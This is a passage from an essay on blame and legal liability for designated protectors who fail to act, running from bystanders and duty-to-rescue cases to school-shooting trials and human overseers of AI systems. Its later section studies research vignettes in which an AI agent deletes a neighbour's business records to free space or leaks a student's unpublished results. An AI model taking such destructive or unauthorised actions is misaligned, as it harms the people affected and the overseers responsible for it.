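One named bystander may be too few to break up a street fight. Almost four people intervened in the average conflict that Philpot and colleagues studied. Shouting at one man to step in may persuade him, but if the others take this to mean that they should stay out, he will be alone between two angry people.

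### Blame for the named person and for everyone else

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the responsibility for helping and the blame for doing nothing, and that each person's portion can be very small. Their experiment didn't measure this, but in a game that Handfield and colleagues ran, sharing responsibility reduced punishment a little, which gives the idea some support.

If Nadia doesn't point at anyone and nobody calls, people might blame all five bystanders a little. If she points at Tom and he does nothing, he will probably get most of the blame. The others can reasonably say they thought he was calling. They have a better excuse than Martin, the sunbather, because they heard someone give Tom the job, while Martin had to assume the lifeguard was watching.

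Naming Tom excuses the other four only while they have reason to believe that the man is getting help. If they see Tom standing there a minute later with his phone still in his pocket, they know that nobody has called. If the duty of rescue starts with the group, as Miller argues, it seems natural that it returns to the group when the chosen person plainly isn't doing it.

Tom's obligation depends on how he responded when Nadia pointed at him. He never agreed to anything, unlike the people on Moriarty's beach, and a stranger can't usually create obligations for someone by shouting at him. But calling would take him almost no effort, and he can see that the others are relying on him. If he can't or won't call, he should at least tell them, so that Nadia can choose somebody else. If he nods and then walks off, that is worse than ignoring the man from the start, because he has also stopped four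 other people from calling.

Nadia could be at fault too. If she points at an eight-year-old or an obviously drunk man, she has chosen badly, though few people would blame her for a mistake made while doing chest compressions. Someone with plenty of time to choose has less excuse. A host who hands the water watcher's card to a guest on his fifth beer and then goes indoors can't escape blame by saying that somebody was in charge of the pool, because he used the card to get rid of his own duty.

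Fear of this kind of blame may also make people avoid being named. Parents may be slow to take the card if everyone knows that only its holder will be blamed for an accident. Short turns help because 15 minutes is a small burden and everyone shares the risk.

These ideas about blame would be easy to test. Readers could see a version of the bus stop story in which Nadia either points at Tom or asks the crowd in general. In both versions, nobody calls and the man dies. Readers would then rate how much Tom, the woman with the rucksack and Nadia are each to blame. To measure the act-omission gap, other readers would judge a matching act, such as Tom or the woman telling the ambulance service that the emergency was a false alarm. If naming works like other role obligations, the gap should be smaller for Tom when Nadia has pointed at him. It should be larger for the woman, because pointing at Tom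 gives her a better excuse for not calling but not for cancelling the ambulance.

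## How criminal law and juries treat protectors who did nothing

Suppose Nadia points at nobody, nobody at the bus stop calls an ambulance, and the man dies. In England and most of the United States, the people who stood there have committed no crime. The common law, which judges made and both countries share, imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy and safe. Law students learn this rule from invented cases, such as an Olympic swimmer who lets a baby drown in a puddle, according to *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The rule isn't popular, according to the same post. A few states, including Rhode Island, Vermont and Wisconsin, require people to help in an emergency, but the penalties are usually minor.

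### Who has a legal duty to act

Judges make exceptions for people in certain relationships, and the outcome of a case can depend on which relationship it is. In 1905, Carroll Beardsley, a married bartender in Pontiac, Michigan, spent a weekend drinking at home with a woman named Blanche Burns while his wife was away. On Monday, Burns began swallowing morphine tablets. Beardsley knocked the box out of her hand and crushed some of the tablets, but she took two more and later fell into a stupor. He was too drunk to carry her, so two other men put her in a lodger's room in the basement. Beardsley asked the lodger to let her out the back way when she woke up. She died that evening.

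A jury convicted Beardsley of manslaughter, but the Michigan Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *People v. Beardsley* (1907). The court held that manslaughter by omission requires a legal duty, not just a moral one, and that Beardsley had no such duty because Burns was an adult who had come willingly and he had never taken charge of her. The judges agreed that everyone has a moral duty to help a person in danger, but thought the only punishment for ignoring it was the disapproval of decent people.

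The same judges cited with approval a Montana case in which a man went to prison for leaving his drunk wife lying in the snow on a winter night, so Beardsley might have lost his appeal if he had been married to Burns. A critic quoted in the textbook chapter *Omissions* thought that a man alone with someone helplessly ill should have to call for help, whether that person is "his wife, his mistress, a prostitute or a Chief Justice".

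The best-known list of exceptions comes from *Jones v. United States* (1962), a D.C. Circuit appeal over a baby who starved. Jones had taken in the two small sons of Shirley Green, whose family she knew. The younger, Anthony, died in hospital at ten months, weighing less than a pound more than at birth. Jones had enough money to feed him, and a doctor had told her a month earlier that he needed to go to hospital.

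The appeal judges named four situations in which failing to act can be a crime:

1. A statute requires the person to care for the victim.
2. The two have a certain relationship, such as parent and child, husband and wife, or captain and crew.
3. The person has a contract to care for the victim.
4. The person has voluntarily taken charge of someone helpless and kept others from helping.

The appeal judges overturned Jones's manslaughter conviction because the trial judge hadn't told the jurors that they must first decide whether she had a duty to care for Anthony. Jones said that Anthony's mother, Green, had been living with them and should have looked after him. Green said that she had lived elsewhere and paid Jones to care for both boys. The appeal judges thought there was enough evidence of neglect for a jury to convict, but a jury had to settle this dispute first, so they ordered a new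 trial.

The list overlaps with the moral sources of a protector's duty but leaves out creating the danger. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley (1995) describe the exception for volunteers more broadly. Their version covers someone who undertakes a rescue, which may signal to others that the situation is under control, and then doesn't help. That could include Tom, if he nodded to Nadia and then walked off.

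The 1902 English case *Rex v Pittwood* shows how a contract can create a duty to act. Pittwood was employed to keep a railway crossing gate near Glastonbury shut whenever a train was passing. One afternoon he opened it for a cart, forgot to shut it and went to lunch. About ten minutes later, a train hit a hay cart on the crossing and killed a man. The court held that Pittwood's negligence was gross enough for manslaughter.

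White had no contract with Pittwood, but the railway had hired Pittwood to protect the public. LawTeacher's *R v Pittwood*, a case summary updated in March 2026, gives this as a reason for the decision and notes that the principle is still good law. So a lifeguard such as Helen can't escape legal liability by saying that she owed her duty only to the company that hired her. But Pittwood had propped the gate open himself, so he did more than fail to act. A gatekeeper who turned up late and found the gate already open would be a cleaner test of how the law treats inaction.

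Many American states modelled their criminal law on the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Under section 2.01(3), an omission can be a crime only if the crime's definition expressly includes omissions or another law imposes a duty to act. *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), a textbook, explains that the other law can be civil, such as contract law. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-203*, which explains a nearly identical provision, gives the example of a building owner who recklessly provided too few fire exits and was guilty of manslaughter when people he had invited in died.

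The code also requires that the person was physically able to act. When these requirements are met, someone who breaks a duty to act faces the same charge and range of sentences as someone who causes the harm by acting. On paper, a lifeguard therefore faces the same penalties for watching a child drown as for pushing the child in, while a stranger goes free for watching and faces decades in prison for pushing.

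### The German discount

German law can treat protectors who fail to act more leniently than those who cause the same harm by acting. Section 13 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998) applies to guarantors, the German legal term for people with a legal responsibility to prevent a harm. If a guarantor's omission is equivalent to committing the offence by acting, it falls under the same provision as the act, but the court may reduce the sentence.

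Under the reduction in section 49, life imprisonment becomes a term of at least three years, the maximum for any fixed term falls by a quarter, and a minimum of five years falls to two. An intentional killing that doesn't count as murder normally carries five to fifteen years, so a guarantor could receive anything from two years to eleven years and three months. Judges can refuse the reduction, so they could deny it to Helen, who watched a boy drown for a bribe, and grant it to a lifeguard who saw him but was too frightened to go in. The same reduction is optional for someone who attempts a crime and fails, and compulsory for someone who helps another person commit a crime.

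German law also punishes bystanders: under section 323c, anyone who fails to give necessary help that could reasonably be expected of them in an emergency risks a fine or up to a year in prison. A bystander who ignores a drowning child therefore faces a lighter sentence than someone responsible for the child, whereas under the common law the bystander faces no penalty and the responsible person faces the full penalty for killing.

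Under Article 11 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), a guarantor's duty to act can come from the law, a contract, creating a risk, or voluntarily joining a group that shares a risk. The last of these would presumably cover climbers on the same rope.

### What lay people would punish

Robinson and Darley tested whether the public agrees with American criminal codes. In their story, one person pushes another into the water, where the victim will probably drown, and somebody else watches and does nothing. In four versions, the watcher only has to throw a nearby flotation device, and he is either a stranger, the victim's parent, a security guard whose contract requires him to make the rescue, or a volunteer who has told someone else that he will do it. Participants either found the pusher and the watcher not guilty or chose a sentence for each on a scale from 0 (guilty but no punishment) to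 11 (death).

| Person judged | Average score | Equivalent sentence | Share who would punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 8.6 | About 24 years | 100% |
| Security guard who watched | 6.2 | 3.8 years | 90% |
| Volunteer who watched | 5.6 | About 2 years | 76% |
| Parent who watched | 5.1 | 1.2 years | 69% |
| Stranger who watched | 2.9 | About 2 months | 48% |

Under the codes, the three protectors would face the same sentence as the pusher, but participants gave them a small fraction of it. The stranger would go free under most codes, but 79% of participants thought he was guilty of a crime, even if many of them wouldn't punish him. Cushman and Young worried that people might copy the law when they choose punishments, but these participants evidently didn't.

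The scores for the three protectors did not differ significantly. The parent's lower score could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that some people spared the parent because losing a child was punishment enough.

The study doesn't show the full act-omission gap for protectors, because the pusher was always somebody else. If participants would have given a guard the usual 8.6 for pushing someone in, his gap is 2.4 points, compared with 5.6 for a stranger. Even if every participant had sentenced the guard to death for pushing, his gap would be 4.8, so his role seems to shrink the gap on this scale. We can't conclude the same about the parent, whose gap could be as large as 5.9.

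However, the scale puts long prison sentences close together. If the guard would get 24 years for pushing, the gap between that and his sentence for doing nothing is still about 21 years, compared with about 24 for the stranger. The guard's role shrinks the gap by more than half in points but by only about a seventh in years.

Participants also attributed different motives to the people in the story. They leaned towards thinking that the pusher wanted the victim to drown, with an average rating of about 6 on a scale where 5 meant "unsure". The protectors averaged between 4.2 and 4.8, and the watching stranger 3.5. Part of the pusher's longer sentence was therefore for malice. Suspected malice may also partly explain why the protectors got longer sentences than the stranger, because participants were more inclined to suspect them of wanting the death.

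In other versions, the watcher was a stranger who would have had to swim out to the victim. When the swim was very dangerous, his average score fell to about 1, equivalent to a day in prison, and 55% of participants found him not guilty. When there was little danger, the score was 2.4, or about a month. Robinson and Darley didn't vary the danger for guards or parents, which is unfortunate because the best-known prosecutions of protectors involve officers who would have had to face a gunman.

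The reported percentages suggest that only about 29 people took part. Robinson's law students helped run the studies in 1990 and 1991, and attitudes to guards and parents may have changed since then. Still, the gap between 24 years and 3.8 years is much too large for the small sample alone to explain.

### Officers who stayed outside

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Scot Peterson, the armed sheriff's deputy assigned to the school, stayed outside the building. Prosecutors charged him with child neglect and other offences, and in June 2023 a jury acquitted him on every count. He said he couldn't tell where the shots were coming from.

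Peterson was the first American school police officer prosecuted for failing to act during a shooting (Levenson, Friedman and colleagues, 2026, *Jury clears former Uvalde police officer of child endangerment or abandonment charges*). The second prosecution followed the attack on Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. Hundreds of officers responded, but 77 minutes passed before they confronted and killed him. Prosecutors have charged only two of them, both from the school district's own police force.

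Adrian Gonzales, the first officer to respond, faced 29 counts of child endangerment or abandonment, one for each child killed or injured, with up to two years in jail on each count. Prosecutors said that he heard gunshots and learned where the gunman was going, but did nothing despite his training. His lawyers said that he never saw the gunman and that he helped evacuate classrooms. On 21 January 2026, after deliberating for about seven hours, the jury acquitted him on all counts.

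The defence also called Gonzales a scapegoat for a failure that involved nearly 400 officers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Uvalde school shooting*. Bystanders make the same excuse, that many others also failed to act. It's weaker for Gonzales than for a passer-by because he had an assigned duty to protect children. But the other officers had protective jobs too, and protectors in a group can leave the work to each other just as easily as strangers can.

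The special prosecutor told jurors that Texans would take an acquittal to mean that officers may stand outside while a gunman kills children. Jason Goss, for the defence, replied that officers would learn from a conviction "don't react, don't respond". The same incentive leads surgeons to give up trauma work. An officer who arrives first and makes a poor decision may end up in court, which he might have avoided by driving more slowly. Goss's argument would be stronger if Gonzales had been charged for something he did. He was charged for failing to act, which gave officers who arrive first a reason to do more.

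The other officer, former police chief Pete Arredondo, has pleaded not guilty to ten counts of endangering or abandoning a child. The counts concern the ten children who were injured and survived, according to KSAT's *Attorney for ex-Uvalde CISD PD Chief Arredondo 'not surprised'* (2026). FOX 7 Austin gives his court date as 22 February 2027.

### Parents who supplied the gun

Juries have treated parents more harshly. In November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. In 2024, separate juries convicted his mother, Jennifer, and his father, James, of involuntary manslaughter, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison. CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review* reports that both are appealing. It calls them the first American parents held responsible for a school shooting by their child, although a mother in Virginia had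 already pleaded guilty to child neglect in 2023 after her six-year-old son shot his teacher with her gun.

The case against the Crumbleys involved acts as well as omissions. James had bought the pistol four days before the shooting, and Jennifer had taken their son to a shooting range to practise with it. On the morning of the shooting, school staff showed them a disturbing drawing he had made. His parents didn't take him home or mention the gun.

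Prosecutors gave jurors two grounds for convicting the parents, either gross negligence or failure in a parent's legal duty to control a child who might hurt others. The judge told the jurors that they didn't all have to choose the same ground, so we can't tell from the verdicts how many condemned the parents for supplying a gun and how many for failing to step in.

Georgia prosecutors charged Colin Gray in 2024, after a shooting that killed four people at Apalachee High School, for both what he did and what he failed to do. They said he had given his 14-year-old son the rifle as a Christmas present, although police had already questioned the boy about online threats.

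An experimenter could isolate the effect of omission by comparing a father who buys his troubled son a pistol with a father who discovers that his son has taken one from an uncle's house and lets him keep it. Both fathers know the same facts about the boy and could easily lock the pistol away. Readers could also judge an uncle who finds the pistol in the boy's room and leaves it there, to see how much being the father adds to the blame.

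These parents also differ from lifeguards in that their duty was to protect other people from their own child. The students at Oxford High School weren't relying on the Crumbleys for their safety as swimmers rely on a lifeguard. Peterson and Gonzales were much closer to being designated protectors, yet both went free. Those outcomes don't necessarily show that people are lenient towards designated protectors who do nothing, because the officers would have had to risk their lives and neither had given the gunman his weapon.

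### Why a verdict is weak evidence of blame

Jurors may acquit someone they strongly blame, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quotes a Supreme Court opinion requiring jurors to be convinced with "utmost certainty". A juror who thought it 80% likely that Gonzales knew where the gunman was should have acquitted him if the case depended on that point, though outside a courtroom most people would consider 80% enough to blame him.

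A statute's wording can also shield someone who clearly had a protective role from conviction. Florida's child neglect law applies to caregivers, meaning parents, adults in the child's household and others responsible for the child's welfare. Peterson's lawyers argued that a school deputy isn't a caregiver. A juror could accept that argument and acquit him of neglect while still thinking he had betrayed the children he was there to protect. The Texas law used in Uvalde, by contrast, covers anyone who places a child in imminent danger, by act or omission, so the dispute there is about what it means to place a child in danger.

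Arredondo's lawyers argued that the indictment described children the gunman had already endangered and did not explain how Arredondo had endangered them. A judge refused to dismiss the charges, but jurors may still find the argument persuasive. Arredondo has also sued the federal government to obtain testimony from 19 border officers who were at the school. He says their testimony would show that they acted on their own training and experience, not because of anything he failed to do. If jurors believe this, they may decide that his inaction made no difference to the delay.

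Causation is a particular problem in homicide cases. The judges in Beardsley's appeal required the omission to be the "immediate and direct cause of death". Suppose a guard ignores a man choking in the next room, and a doctor testifies that the man had a 60% chance of surviving with prompt help. Many people would blame the guard as much as if rescue had been certain, since he didn't know the odds. But the prosecution can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the man would have lived, so the guard may escape a manslaughter conviction.

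The jurors aren't a representative sample of the community either. Gonzales's lawyers argued that everyone in Uvalde County would judge the evidence through their own grief, and the court moved the trial to Corpus Christi, according to KSAT's *'I'm just thankful'* (2026). By June 2026, a judge was considering whether to move Arredondo's trial too, as ABC News reported in *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court* (2026). Moving a trial is fair to defendants, but it excludes many of the people who blame them most. Prosecutors also tend to bring the cases they think they can win, so convictions can't show how the public would judge the parents and officers who were never tried.

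Even jurors who agree on the facts have no way to express how much blame they assign. In the Jones case, Anthony's mother stood trial alongside Jones. During deliberations, the jurors sent the judge a note, which the foreman later reconstructed from memory, asking whether they could find both women guilty but recommend clemency for only one. The judge replied that they could only find each woman guilty or not guilty. They convicted Jones and acquitted the boy's mother.

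## People assigned to oversee AI systems

An overseer is a person assigned to watch an AI system and step in when needed. Like lifeguards, overseers spend most of their time watching while nothing goes wrong, and when they fail, they often fail by doing nothing. If people blame lifeguards heavily for inaction, they might blame overseers in the same way, but two differences could reduce that blame. Some overseers have very little power to change what happens, and an AI system has usually failed before its overseer does, so people can blame the system instead.

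### The Uber safety driver

One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over if the car made a mistake. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

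The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. To avoid erratic stops, Uber had disabled emergency braking during computer-controlled driving and relied on the safety driver to brake. The car warned Vasquez only a fraction of a second before it hit Herzberg. The board concluded that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to stop its safety drivers becoming complacent.

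In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

If an ordinary driver had killed Herzberg on the same road while looking at the same phone, we would say that he hit her, even though he too was at fault for failing to look up and brake. Vasquez also looked at her phone and didn't brake, but the computer was driving, so it seems more natural to say that she failed to stop the car from hitting Herzberg. Automation can turn an act into an omission without changing what the person does. If people were as lenient about a safety driver's omissions as they are about a stranger's, we would expect them to judge Vasquez less harshly than the ordinary driver.

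The case shows that prosecutors can treat an overseer's inaction as a serious crime, but it is weak evidence of how much people blamed her, because no jury reached a verdict. A plea bargain reflects what each side feared from a trial, and in this case the defence could have spent weeks describing Uber's decisions.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to appoint overseers for many other systems. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the provider, which develops the system, has to make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills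 and competence under Article 26(2).

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the law firm Garrigues, the date for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

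Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because two overseers could easily leave the work to each other, as bystanders do.

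The fines for breaking these rules fall on organisations, so the Act gives individual overseers a job but no penalty for doing it badly. An overseer who ignored an obvious fault would mostly risk losing the job or, if somebody died, being prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, as Vasquez was.

The Act also requires independent bodies to check certain high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, before companies can sell them. European law already uses such bodies for medical devices, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality controls of a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, but must act if it has evidence that something is wrong. Under this ruling, an outside auditor has a more limited duty to look for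 trouble than a lifeguard does.

The table compares these roles by the marks of a full designation.

| Mark | Uber safety driver | Overseer under the AI Act | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Yes | Yes, within the organisation | Yes, usually a firm |
| Acceptance | Yes, by taking the job | Unclear if a manager adds it to an existing job | Yes, by contract |
| Defined harm and people | Crashes involving one car | Harm to anyone the system affects | Failure to meet a standard |
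| Power to act | Brake and steering wheel | Required by law, varies in practice | Can refuse approval |
| Public knowledge | Partial | Usually little | Often, through a certificate |

The safety driver is most like a lifeguard. An employee who spends an hour a day checking a hiring system could be much more like the fire monitor whose manager added her to a list while she was on holiday.

### From lifeguards to overseers

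The argument that people will blame overseers as they blame lifeguards has four premises:

1. Organisations assign particular people to oversee an AI system.
2. Those people can step in and prevent the harm.
3. Other people know that the overseers have this duty.
4. When someone with a known duty and the power to act does nothing, people blame them far more than a bystander, and nearly as much as someone who caused the harm by acting.

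The last premise is uncertain even for lifeguards. Haidt and Baron's evidence concerned friends and bosses, and Robinson and Darley's participants would have given a security guard who watched someone drown a much shorter sentence than the person who pushed the victim in. So the argument can't show that people would judge an overseer's acts and omissions alike. At most, it predicts a smaller difference than for somebody with no duty to watch the system.

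The easiest premise to satisfy is that particular people are assigned to oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate and say it "requires explicit assignment". But they expect several people to share the oversight. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. Doctors review what the tool flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool is getting worse over time.

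If the tool and the doctor both miss a bleed, the safety officer is hardly to blame, because she can learn almost nothing about a trend from one missed bleed. If the tool has been missing bleeds for three months, she is the obvious person to blame, rather than a doctor who saw a handful of those scans. Splitting up oversight doesn't have to weaken anyone's duty as long as each person knows which failures they are responsible for. A hospital that simply told all three to watch the tool would recreate the problem of the parents around the pool.

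Public knowledge of the duty matters more for reliance than for blame. People who read about a crash or sit on a jury learn who the overseer was, even if the victim never knew. Swimmers go further out because they can see a lifeguard, but somebody applying for a loan online doesn't take more risks because an overseer at the bank is checking the software. The people who rely on the overseer are mostly managers and regulators, who may accept a riskier system because a person is watching it. Herzberg probably knew nothing about Vasquez, but Uber relied on Vasquez when it turned off the emergency braking.

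### Whether overseers can step in

The argument is weakest on whether overseers can prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it, which creates an illusion of human control.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how a loss of control affects overseers themselves. They had 274 online participants monitor a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time, the drone got into difficulty, a signal sounded, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two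 or one. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

The participants with one option made better and faster decisions than everyone else. After the crash, they also felt less morally responsible, thought they had contributed less to it and felt they had known less about what was going on. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options.

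Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. But in the tenth video, no choice could have saved the drone, and people with six options still felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. Having several options seems to have made people feel responsible whether or not any of them would have worked. The researchers warn that designers might therefore be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices".

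We also can't infer from these ratings how other people would judge the overseers, because nobody else rated them, the crash harmed no one, and the participants were not experienced overseers. The experiment provides little evidence about omissions either, because participants rejected every action in only about 50 of some 2,800 decisions (the paper gives 50 in one place and 44 in another), and rejecting everything couldn't have resolved the situation.

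An overseer whose interface gives her only one option resembles a safety officer who can see that a scaffold is about to give way but can't halt the work. Malle and colleagues' path model predicts that people who know about the missing options will blame the overseer less, because she lacked the capacity to prevent the harm. People who know only her job title may assume that she could have done something. A company that wanted to deflect blame would therefore have a reason to publicise the title and say little about the interface.

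An overseer's power also depends on their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends, and Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that this duty falls only on the provider, although the bias also has motivational and organisational causes that the provider doesn't control.

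In training on automation bias, people learn that they will probably stop paying attention, but this doesn't make paying attention much easier. A bank employee who approves 300 loan recommendations a day may seem more blameworthy for missing a bad one if she has had this training, because she can no longer say she wasn't warned. It would be fairer to ask whether a careful person in her position would have caught the mistake.

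It is hard to judge whether someone overseeing an AI system was careful enough, because there is no settled standard of careful oversight. Some lifeguard trainers teach that guards should be able to scan their zone in 10 seconds and reach a swimmer within another 20. By contrast, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it will often be difficult to prove that automation bias occurred, since nobody may know what the right decision would have been.

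### Overseeing an agent that works alone

The lifeguard comparison fits worst for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests for dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, she might as well write them herself. If she only checked general patterns occasionally, she could easily miss a message that breaks a confidence.

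They argue that the overseer should do much of her work in advance, by writing down the rules and values the agent has to follow and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects its records and improves the rules. She still has to step in when the agent asks, so this doesn't replace ordinary supervision.

Most of the research leader's possible failures then happen before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the agent sends a student's unpublished results to a journalist, either because she had carelessly told it to answer journalists' questions in full or because she had carelessly given it no rule about unpublished work. The harm is the same in both versions, and she could have prevented it with one sentence. People can easily identify her instruction as the cause in the first version. In the second, they would have to pick out the missing rule from the countless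 rules she never wrote.

Her role should help them do that, just as Bob's promise to water the plants made his failure stand out from everybody else's. A research leader is supposed to protect her students' unpublished work, which is a reason to expect a smaller act-omission gap for her than for a friend who helped set up the agent and didn't think of the rule either.

Baum and colleagues argue for what they call strict moral answerability. Because she could have taken precautions earlier, she owes the student an explanation of what happened, even if she wasn't at fault. They don't claim that people would or should blame her for every such leak. Someone can accept their view and still think she deserves no blame, for example if she wrote a clear rule and the agent ignored it. Asking survey participants only whether she was "responsible" would conflate answerability with blame.

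### Blame for the human beside the machine

Long before these agents existed, people worried that operators took the blame for failures of automation. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

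Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At the plant, a valve stuck open while a control room light made it appear closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. On the aircraft, the autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the startled pilots put the plane into a stall. Many of the errors people remember from these accidents were actions the operators took after the automation had left them in a confusing situation. The moral crumple zone can therefore raise blame for acts as well as omissions, so Elish's argument doesn't imply that the gap between them shrinks. Her case studies also can't show how much people would have blamed the operators of a less automated system.

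Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian, and measured how much participants blamed each driver. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and the second could override the first. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. However, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that a later study of automated cars found that people blamed the automated drivers more.

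Awad and colleagues came close to comparing an overseer's act with an overseer's omission. In some of their stories, the second driver failed to correct the main driver's mistake. In others, the main driver was doing fine until the second driver took over and caused the crash. But only in the first kind of story did the second driver have somebody to share the blame with. If people blamed the omission less, shared blame could be the reason.

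*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation then found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the stories didn't say which team member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two using sliders from 0 to 100.

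Participants assigned the human employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI system, both when they imagined themselves as the employee and when they judged somebody else. The difference ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14, as the paper gives slightly different figures for the largest result. When participants judged somebody else, the employee's share rose from between 51 and 55 to about 65.

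The slider makes it hard to tell whether people blamed the employee more. Suppose a reader thinks that Jo, the employee, deserves 30 units of blame whoever she works with. If the reader thinks a human colleague also deserves 30, the slider goes in the middle, at 50. If the reader thinks an AI system deserves only 15, Jo's share is 30 out of 45, and the slider goes to 67. Jo's share is 17 points higher with the AI system, although the reader blames her the same amount in both cases. Separate ratings for Jo and her teammate would have avoided this problem.

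Participants also thought that the human had more autonomy than the AI system, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in one experiment. If perceived autonomy is the reason for the difference, an official overseer with the authority to overrule the system should attract an even larger share. But nobody in these stories was an overseer. The stories also didn't specify whether the employee had made the error or only failed to catch it, so they can't be used to compare acts with omissions. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the studies, though the result appeared in all four.

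### Mock jurors and the duty to prevent harm

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a duty. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four civil cases involving generative AI. Participants divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the victim, the company and the user, such as whether each should have prevented the harm because of a role, a promise or an earlier warning, and whether each could have.

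The researchers ranked the parties by these answers. Someone who unintentionally contributed to the harm ranked higher if they had either a duty or the capacity to prevent it, and higher still if they had both. In comparisons between two such parties, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. This supports Malle and colleagues' claim that obligation and capacity both affect blame, but it comes from a follow-up analysis. The preregistered test also required parties with the same rank to get similar shares, and fewer than half of the answers passed it. Because the ranking counted obligation and capacity equally, we can't tell how much of the effect was due to obligation.

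In the case most like a failure of oversight, Mr V, a shop owner, had assured his neighbour that he would manage their shared server. He ignored two emails recommending backups and didn't label the files. The neighbour then gave an AI system the password so it could fix a slow website. To free up space, it deleted all order and delivery records more than a week old, most of which belonged to Mr V's shop. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, participants assigned Mr V about 41% of the fault on average.

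That is a lot of fault for someone who mainly failed to take precautions, but he isn't a clean example of a protector because he was also the victim and had set up the shared account himself. Participants also read instructions that used a surgeon who doesn't wash his hands as an example of legal fault. Learning that a failure to act can count as fault may have made them less lenient about other omissions.

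About a quarter of the answers initially gave the AI system some of the fault. When participants had to reassign that fault, the user's or the victim's share rose in 71 of 97 answers. In 26, it rose by more than it would have if the participant had increased all the remaining shares proportionally. Some of the blame for an AI system therefore seems to shift to people near it, as Elish would expect. None of the cases included an overseer, who would be an obvious person to receive that blame.

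### Approving a mistake and failing to stop one

None of these experiments had people judge an act and a matching omission both by an assigned overseer and by someone without that assignment, so none shows whether being assigned to oversee an AI system changes the act-omission gap.

The main difficulty in studying how people judge overseers is finding an act and an omission that differ in nothing else. Real AI systems offer a way to do this. Some carry out a recommendation only if a person approves it, while others go ahead unless a person stops them. Wrongly letting a recommendation through is therefore an act in the first kind of system and an omission in the second.

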